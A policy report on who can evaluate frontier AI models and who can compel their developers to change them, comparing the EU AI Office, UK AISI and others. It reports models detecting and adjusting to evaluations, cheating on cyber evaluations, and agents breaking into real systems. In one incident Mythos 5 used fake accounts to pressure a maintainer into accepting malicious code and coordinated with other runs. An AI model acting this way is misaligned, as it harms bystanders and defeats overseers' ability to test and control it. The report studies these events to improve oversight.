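# Who can know what a frontier AI model can do, and who can compel its developer to change it

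## The two powers and the steps that connect them

Governing the most capable AI models requires the power to establish credibly what a model can do and the power to make its developer act on the findings. Different bodies often hold these two powers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models but cannot order a developer to change one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the EU waited from April to September of that year for access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

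A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer is the company that trains the model, called the provider in EU law. An evaluator is a person or body that tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and may work for the developer, for a government or for neither. A safeguard is a measure that keeps people from using a model for harm, such as a filter on requests. A developer can release one model as two products with different safeguards. According to Techzine, Anthropic's Fable 5 is the same model as its Mythos 5 with more restrictions. A cloud provider rents out the computers on which developers train and run their models. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own products or work, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on one.

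### Epistemic power

Epistemic power is the ability to produce knowledge about a model that others accept. It needs access, skill and credibility.

Access means being able to examine the model itself, and it comes in degrees. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is now testing Mythos 5, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said in which configuration. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that different versions can give different results, so a test of one may reveal little about another.

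Skill is the capacity to design tests, run them and interpret the results. It is scarce, and developers pay far more for it than governments do. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) describes how UK AISI partly overcame this by booking technical salaries as research spending, which lets it offer experts double the ordinary civil-service rate. The Commission offers its technology specialists annually renewable contracts that last six years at most. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

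A finding is credible if people who did not run the test will rely on it. A developer has better access to its own model than anybody else, and often more skill, but it also has an obvious interest in the result. A second difficulty remains however independent the tester is. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it, and argues that even full access to a model's internal parameters and training records does not solve the problem. If that is right, a tester can have both access and skill, and the finding may still deserve doubt.

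Other writers use "epistemic power" more broadly. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats it as one of five kinds of power, along with economic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and traces how they flow among people, states, enterprises and AI systems.

### Coercive power

Coercive power is legal or practical authority, backed by a sanction, to make someone change what they do with a model. The practical form can simply be a cloud provider's right to cut off a customer. The public form consists of legal authority, a trigger, a sanction, and reach over the party concerned.

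Legal authority is a rule that lets a particular body give a particular kind of order. The EU's AI Act provides such rules in separate articles. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that came into force in August: Article 91 covers demands for documents and information, Article 92 evaluations of a model and access to it, Article 93 corrective measures, and Article 101 fines. Britain has nothing comparable for frontier models, though in October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. In a hostile reading of the amendment, Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies.

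The trigger is what an authority must show before it may act, and its wording determines which findings count. For example, suppose a statute lets a minister suspend a model once it has caused serious damage. The minister could not suspend a model because a test showed it could take down a power grid, however good the test, since no damage has occurred yet.

A sanction gives the recipient of an order a reason to obey it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum EU fine for a model provider is 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For the largest developers, the percentage sets the maximum fine.

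Legal reach is the easiest part to overlook. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, observes that this puts them outside British jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act extends to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU. But *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, finds it unclear whether the Act would apply if a developer blocked a model for users in the EU and somebody elsewhere used it to attack systems in the EU. Someone drafting a law against that risk would probably want it to cover such a case.

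### Orders that seek knowledge, and findings that need no order

Some acts use the power to know and the power to compel at once. An information demand, for example, is a legal order to hand over documents or access. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal demands on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks understated them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable class, had to answer additional questions about that class's specific duties.

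Such a demand can secure access. It doesn't give the authority people with the skill to judge what arrives, and it adds only a little credibility, because the answers remain the provider's account of its own model. The power to evaluate goes further, since the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It is unclear how far officials will want to rely on compulsion. When ENISA finally received Mythos 5, five weeks after the Commission's powers began, the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

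A published finding can change behaviour without compelling anyone. Within six days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI published its tests of the model's hacking ability, and two days later the British government sent business leaders an open letter of advice, which no company had a duty to follow, as Farrell recounts. Findings can also influence the developer in private. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the institute works with developers to find weaknesses and fix them before wide use. Accident investigators in other industries have long worked similarly, without enforcement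 powers of their own.

This arrangement works well as long as the developer agrees with the finding. An order would matter most when the developer disagrees, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

The idea that a body can regulate without coercive power is older than frontier AI. In *The New European Agencies*, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1997) wrote about EU agencies that lacked the powers regulators normally have. Most of them could only provide information and cooperate with other institutions, which seemed to limit them to a supporting role. Majone thought they might turn this restriction to their advantage, because a good deal of evidence suggested that "regulation by information is often more effective than direct regulation". He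 added that information changes expectations and behaviour only if people find it credible, and that credibility depends above all on reputation. Membership of an international network could help, because an agency that slanted its results for political reasons would lose standing with its foreign counterparts and find them less willing to cooperate the next time. This gives the agency a motive to protect its independence.

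UK AISI fits this description fairly well. It has no power to give developers orders, it has a strong technical reputation, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Some people want to keep it without that power. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that AISI not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted and independent technical body.

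Majone's argument is harder to apply to frontier models, however, because an evaluator without legal powers gets its access from the companies whose conduct its findings are supposed to influence. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 before release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The company gave no reason, and there is no evidence that the institute's earlier findings influenced the decision. But the case shows that a good reputation does not guarantee access to the next model, and frank findings could make developers less willing to invite an evaluator back.

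### Six links from access to compliance

For a finding to end in a binding change, six things have to happen in order:

1. **Access.** An evaluator gets to examine the model.
2. **Finding.** The evaluator establishes something about the model that others can rely on.
3. **Delivery to an authority.** The finding reaches a body with the power to act, in a form that body can use.
4. **Trigger.** The finding proves the fact that the law requires.
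5. **Order.** The authority issues a corrective order, which is a binding instruction to fix, restrict or withdraw the model.
6. **Compliance.** The addressee carries out the order.

Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three stages. The first is information, where outsiders can observe the conduct. The second is debate, where the responsible party must justify that conduct before a competent body. The third is judgment, where that body can impose consequences. This report divides the sequence into six links because arrangements for AI often fail between those three stages, for instance when the knowledge exists but the competent body never receives it.

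If any one step fails, the others have no binding effect. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company knew what had happened and the EU was days away from having enforcement powers, but whether the information reached the EU was left to chance. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, 高 reports. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 may run into trouble at the next step, because it is still unclear, according to The Next Web, what would happen if they uncovered a serious problem.

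The last link can fail partially. In June 2026 a US government directive barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide until the restrictions ended on 30 June. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, nevertheless kept their access to the preview version. The same order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which took away its chance to learn what the model could do.

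An authority can also act when the early steps are missing, but with only partial knowledge of the system. Rost describes the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The state's supreme court could not verify the program's method, which was a trade secret. But it had full power over how judges used the program, so it required written warnings and forbade judges to let the score decide a sentence. These were sensible precautions, of the sort a court orders when it cannot find out whether a program works.

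The US Food and Drug Administration is a useful comparison because it holds both powers and nearly all the steps that connect them. It reviews evidence on a medical device before sale and can demand label changes, recall the device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates its accountability for AI devices as strong, though Rost applied the scale alone and offers it for others to check. Most of those devices are narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers can still assess. Frontier models are not narrow, and giving one agency both powers would not by itself give it the skill to assess them.

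### Who holds what

The table gives the formal position of the main bodies at the start of December 2026. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body inside the US Commerce Department.

| Body | What it can know | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Results of its own tests, on models that developers agree to share | Nothing |
| AI Office (European Commission) | Documents it demands, and evaluations for which it can require access | Corrective measures up to withdrawal from the EU market; fines |
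| ENISA | Results of its own tests, on models that developers grant it | Nothing |
| CAISI | Results of its own tests, on models that developers share | Nothing in its own right |
| US government, through export controls | What its agencies and the developers report to it | An end to foreign access, as in June 2026 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessments and filings that providers submit before a public launch | Correction or suspension of a service offered to the public in China |
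| The developer | Whatever it chooses to test | Any change to its own model |

The developer belongs in the table because it has both powers over its own model and needs nobody's permission to use them. Anthropic tested Mythos in April 2026, judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected partners. Farrell observes that EU law does not usually leave decisions of this weight to manufacturers of medicines, aircraft or chemicals. Within about a week of Anthropic's decision, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model of similar ability that it planned to release far less restrictively.

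## Getting access to the model

Access can mean anything from an ordinary user account to the developer's internal records. People can answer different questions with each level, so an agreement that grants "access" without saying which kind leaves it largely unclear what they will be able to find out.

### What each level can show

The lowest level is the public interface, the chat window or API that any customer can use. Testing there shows what an ordinary user can get the product to do, but not what the model is capable of. If the model doesn't produce an attack program when asked, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the request. The tester also has to wait for a public release, which Mythos never had. Anthropic has supplied it only to approved organisations.

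Measuring a model's capability requires a version with the safeguards removed. The UK AI Security Institute used such versions for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It ran OpenAI's models against a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and both Astra models solved it. The institute cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, where safeguards are on. They show a government what to expect if the safeguards fail or somebody steals the model. To test how easily the safeguards fail, an evaluator needs the protected version and preferably some knowledge of how the protection works. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had worked with early safeguards and with data from its classifiers,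 the programs that screen requests, while they looked for ways around the safeguards.

A third level of access covers the model's visible reasoning. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only part of it. An evaluator who can read all of it can investigate why a model did something, such as whether a harmful action was a mistake or deliberate, and whether the model suspected it was being tested. But the written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced the answer. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, Anthropic admitted that late in its evaluation it had discovered oversights that had put it at risk of relying too heavily on reasoning traces.

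The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and training adjusts them. An evaluator with access to the weights can examine the model's internal activity while it works, or retrain a copy to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back. These methods can help detect a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test, but researchers can interpret only some of what they find inside.

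An evaluator can also learn little from the weights about how a model came to behave as it does. For that, they need the training data, the training logs and the saved earlier versions of the model. These records can show whether the answers to a test were in the training data, when a behaviour first appeared, and whether the model did damage during training. OpenAI went back through such records and learned that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. An outsider could have tested the finished model for months without finding this out.

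The last level is access to the developer's staff and internal documents, which can show what the company knew and what it decided. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. It announced the model six weeks later. Outsiders know this because the company chose to publish it. An evaluator with a right to documents and interviews could ask what the reviewers looked at and who had the authority to stop the deployment. The evaluator would also need access to the model to check the answers.

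### Consent, contract and legal demand

Evaluators of frontier models have mostly relied on developers' consent, which can give them access very quickly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and ENISA had access within about a week. A developer may also show a tester it trusts things that no statute lists. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government testers access to models at several stages of development and to internal security information.

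Access to an unreleased model usually limits the evaluator's freedom, because the developer will want confidentiality and may want to read the report before publication. Such a review could keep details useful to attackers out of a report on hacking ability, but it also gives the developer a chance to soften the conclusions. Readers should therefore know which terms applied. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results, budgets and limitations in some detail, but not the terms on which the institute had access to the model.

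A contract turns some of this goodwill into rights, but those rights are limited if the contract was written for another purpose. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic provided Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity only, subject to its usual policy on prohibited uses. A bank that searches its own software for vulnerabilities under those terms will learn a lot about the software but only incidentally about the model. A government that buys AI services could do better by making access a condition of purchase, with a right to test each new version and publish the results. How much access it could get would depend on how much the developer wanted the sale. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic resisted certain military uses of its models and was then left out of a deal for US classified networks. A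 company willing to lose that customer might also refuse a testing clause it disliked.

A legal demand doesn't depend on the developer's consent, so it is the natural way to get documents that a company would rather not share. In October 2026 the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It also notes that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all, and such a dispute can slow a demand down.

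| Route | Speed | Depth | Risk of withdrawal | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Days if the developer is willing, no limit if it is not | Whatever the developer offers, which can be a lot | High, since each new model needs new consent | Confidentiality, perhaps review before publication, and some freedom to criticise |
| Contract | The time it takes to negotiate | What the contract lists | Low during the term, high at renewal | Whatever the contract restricts, including how it may use the model |
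| Legal demand | Slow, and slower if the developer contests it | Documents, and the model where the law provides for it | Low, unless another government forbids the developer to comply | Little to the developer, apart from goodwill, but the law may impose secrecy |

A legal demand is the only one of these ways to get access that an authority can count on when a developer is unwilling. But it is a poor substitute for consent in the weeks before a release, when testers need the developer's engineers to answer questions the same day. An authority that could use either would normally ask first and keep the demand in reserve, which is roughly what the European Commission set out to do with Mythos.

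### The EU's five months without Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI had published its results by 13 April, so it had the model by then. It may well have had it before the announcement, because Anthropic mentions unnamed government organisations among the outside testers. In the United States, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CAISI was testing the model and that the National Security Agency was using it. Even in Anthropic's home country, access did not follow official responsibility. CISA, the agency that protects American civilian networks, had received a briefing but no access, while more than 40 companies and organisations had the model.

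The Commission had no access to the model. Schaefer reports that, according to the Commission's spokesman, it had been asking for weeks by 11 May and had met Anthropic four or five times. Anthropic had also declined to appear at a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. At that hearing, the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, reminded members that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August. The Commission's spokesman said more bluntly that after that date the Commission would make sure it got access if needed, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

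In the same week, OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the EU its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with security briefings from its engineers. Its representative, the former British finance minister George Osborne, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". An authority can use this kind of rivalry between developers, but it will tend to get the models whose developers want outsiders to test them. The EU learned very little about Mythos from access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), UK AISI reported two days after that briefing that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the April version.

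Schaefer's article offers two possible explanations for why Britain got access and the EU did not. He reports that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. He also quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who suggested that Anthropic might want only the best testers while limiting bureaucracy and the risk of leaks. Law considered the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas UK AISI had a proven record. Both explanations could be true, and later events lend some support to each.

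At a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains, and the two sides still had to agree terms. Within days of Fable 5's public release in June, the US export order cut off foreign users. On 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended, the Commission said that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). On 10 September it confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September.

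The export order explains only a few weeks of the delay, in June. About eight weeks passed between the announcement and the offer, and another ten between the end of the restrictions and the Commission's confirmation. Some of that time presumably went on terms and security arrangements, and American reluctance may have outlasted the order. It is also hard to tell how much the threat of a legal demand achieved. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission's powers began and handed over the model more than a month after they began. The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement.

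ENISA, which got access to Anthropic's model, does not enforce the AI Act. Article 92 gives the power to evaluate a model to the Commission, acting through the AI Office. By all public accounts, ENISA's access was voluntary, so The Next Web overstates the Act's role when it presents ENISA's tests as one of the first examples of the Act's system at work. OpenAI's offer in May included the AI Office, but in Anthropic's case ENISA has to pass its findings to another institution before anyone can act on them. Terms of access that restrict whom ENISA may tell could prevent this. Anyone negotiating such terms should get the right to pass findings to the enforcing authority in writing.

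### Late disclosure, short windows and withdrawn access

An evaluator that relies on a developer for access also relies on it to report incidents. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later.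 The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach for another week.

OpenAI's silence accounts for only part of this delay. For up to 54 days the company apparently did not know what its agent had done. For 29 days it knew and did not tell the agency, and the remaining nine days were due to delay within the Australian government. A duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened the 29 days but not the 54, which call for a duty to monitor agents while they run. The reporting duty would also have helped less if the report had gone to the same inbox. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and conceded that it should have handled its response better. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits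 Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Pre-release testers also have little time. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, for each attempt at its simulated attacks. Performance was still improving when the budget ran out, and the institute expected more computing power to improve it further. A tester with a few days and a fixed budget may therefore report a lower limit on what the model can do, which a hurried reader could mistake for the upper limit. The model can also change between tests. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the institute's second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, but the version tested in May completed it in three of ten attempts. An agreement that covers one version for one period would have missed this change. Testing after release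 avoids the time pressure, but eWeek points out that it excludes the institute from the period when safeguards can still change before launch.

Britain's own access was less secure than it had looked in April. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A likely reason, which emerged later that month, is that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior official justified this to Politico by saying that the developers are American and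 that Washington handles every new frontier model this way. Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, which fits the policy only if American officials had finished testing Astra first.

This was a request, and the companies had been cooperating with Britain voluntarily, so no court could have helped the institute. Washington reversed its position in October after British lobbying. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that testing would continue, but when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

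Some critics concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex as saying that an institute reliant on volunteers "has no teeth". A British statute would have made it harder for Anthropic to refuse, but the American government could still have intervened. If Washington had turned its request into an export order, the company would have faced two incompatible legal duties, and it would probably have obeyed the government with jurisdiction over its headquarters. A legal demand for access helps an evaluator much more when the developer is unwilling than when the developer's home government objects. When the home government objects, an agreement between the two governments is more useful.

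### Theft, leaks and secure testing

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards indefinitely, and no order to the developer can undo that. A leaked login does less lasting damage because the developer can cancel it, but until then a login to a version without safeguards can be used for hacking. CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord channel got into Mythos within weeks of its announcement, though the report's source was an unnamed member of the group.

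These risks are a better reason to put conditions on access than to refuse it. Most tests don't require the evaluator to hold the weights. The model can stay on the developer's servers while a few named testers use it from secured machines, with every session logged. Testers can study the model's internals on the developer's premises, or on a locked-down computer that releases results but not the weights. ENISA and Anthropic discussed an arrangement for what a source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* called "secure access". Every additional user adds some risk, and an agency without a record of handling such models may add more than most. But since more than 40 organisations already have access, the risk of a leak could justify little more than making ENISA wait for a secure connection.

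Besides theft, testing carries the risk that the model will reach systems outside the test environment. On 9 September, the day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. In one of them, The Next Web reports, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download software. An evaluator therefore has to contain the model as well as keep intruders out, and a developer can fairly refuse access to an evaluator that cannot show it can do both.

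In remote testing, however, the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer may be able to see every question the evaluator asks and could adjust the model to the test. The evaluator also has to take the developer's word that the version it is testing is the one customers use. An agreement can address part of this by barring the developer from reading the sessions or training on them, and by requiring it to identify the exact version and settings under test. Verifying the version requires a technical comparison with the deployed model, which the evaluator has to request before testing begins.

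## Producing a finding that others can rely on

In May 2026 a version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten simulated attacks on a company network. An official who wants to restrict such a model has to know what the six successes prove, and the developer's lawyers will ask about the four failures. The answers depend on how the evaluators planned the test and what they recorded.

### From a claim to a reported result

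An evaluation meant to support a decision starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that the model, with its safeguards off and no human help, can take over a small company network that nobody is defending. Nobody can test a claim as vague as "this model is dangerous". The wording also matters legally, because a law may depend on what the model is capable of or on what the public can get out of it, and these need different tests. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one without disputing the whole document.

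The evaluator then chooses tasks as proxies for the capability the claim is about. UK AISI has narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, and grades them from novice to expert. It also has cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a series of steps. Narrow tasks are easier to repeat many times, while a range is closer to a real attack. Both are best kept unpublished, because otherwise a model may have been trained on the answers.

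Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. It covers the instructions, the software tools the model can use, the number of attempts and the computing budget. With poor elicitation, the result depends as much on the tester's work as on the model's ability. High scores can mislead too, so someone has to read the records of what the model did. A model may have come across the answer in a badly built test system, which doesn't show that it can break in. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

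A test of a model's safeguards means little unless the evaluator reports how skilled the testers were, how long they had and what they knew about the safeguards.

The next step is to estimate the uncertainty. For its graphs of hacking ability, UK AISI resamples its tasks and test runs at random 1,000 times, recalculates the result each time, and shades the ranges that contain the middle 50% and 95% of the results. The shading shows how much chance might have affected the result, through the choice of tasks or through individual runs. It doesn't show how the result would change with a larger budget, so the budget has to appear next to the graph, along with the test's other limits, such as the model version, the tools, and any abilities the evaluator had no time to examine.

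### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluator knows it has that ability, but a failure may be due to a lack of skill, poor instructions, a missing tool or too small a budget.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, shows how much a model's measured performance depends on its token budget. The researchers tested each model at increasing token limits and recorded how performance changed. Models solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. One simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, took models at least 30 million tokens to complete.

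The token budget had a large effect on AISI's main summary measure, the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are probably the ones a regulator worries about most. It also distorts the trend. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. When the researchers allowed 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. An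 authority that used the smaller budget to schedule its next review could easily hold it too late.

More compute doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual compute budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, as it can in programming and hacking. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. But the main result rests on more than hacking tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including mathematics and software engineering. They also warn that a low score may reflect the setup of the test. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Brown proposed that developers include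 curves of performance against compute in the frameworks they use to judge whether a model is safe.

This makes it easier for an authority to show that a model can do something than for a developer to show that it can't. The authority needs only one genuine success, which even a crude test may supply, while the developer has to argue indirectly for an upper bound. It can point to a performance curve that has stopped rising, or to skilled testers who tried different tools and still fell far short. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it checks by testing whether more compute still lets a model complete harder tasks. Even a good argument of this kind goes out of date, because an attack that nobody can afford this year may become affordable next year as tokens get cheaper.

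### What 300 failed attempts prove

Tests of safeguards have a similar problem, and here simple arithmetic shows its size. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and every one fails. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)^300. By the usual convention, 95% confidence excludes any value of *p* that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. Solving

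(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

gives *p* = 0.0099, or just under 1%. A good shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts. So the 300 failures are compatible with a success rate of anything from zero to about 1%.

At a success rate of 1%, somebody who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. To get the upper limit on that rate down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and a person with 1,000 tries could still have a 63% chance.

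The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Testers can break the first assumption without noticing. If their 300 attempts are 15 tricks, each worded in 20 ways, and the wording makes no difference, they have made only 15 independent attempts. Fifteen failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 18%.

Real attackers learn from each refusal, change their approach, and share whatever works. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (bypasses that work across many different requests) against the best-defended systems. Once someone has found such a bypass, the average success rate of earlier attempts is irrelevant to anyone who has a copy. A report on safeguards should therefore also state how much time and skill the first successful bypass required, if there was one.

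### A test that reached a real software project

In late July 2026 an evaluation at UK AISI went wrong, which also illustrates the problem of independence. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. In ten runs a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it admitted that several cases had come close.

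AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the developer's filters against hacking, so the model didn't break out of the test environment. Both steps are common practice when measuring the most a model can do. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI published its account a week later.

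Some of the tasks were also faulty, because AISI's instructions put off limits a part of the network that the model needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. The faulty instructions explain part of the behaviour, but the model also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. Anthropic accepted part of the blame in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it attributed this and other testing incidents to poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

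Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The standard calculation would put the underlying rate between about 11% and 35%, but it doesn't apply here because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

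The institute has since changed its rules. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block a model's actions during a run. It is also adding checks that a permitted solution exists, and it now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. A model confined to a closed network may perform worse than one with internet access, which would push the lower bound down. But the rules still seem worthwhile, because an evaluator that attacks bystanders will soon lose both public trust and access.

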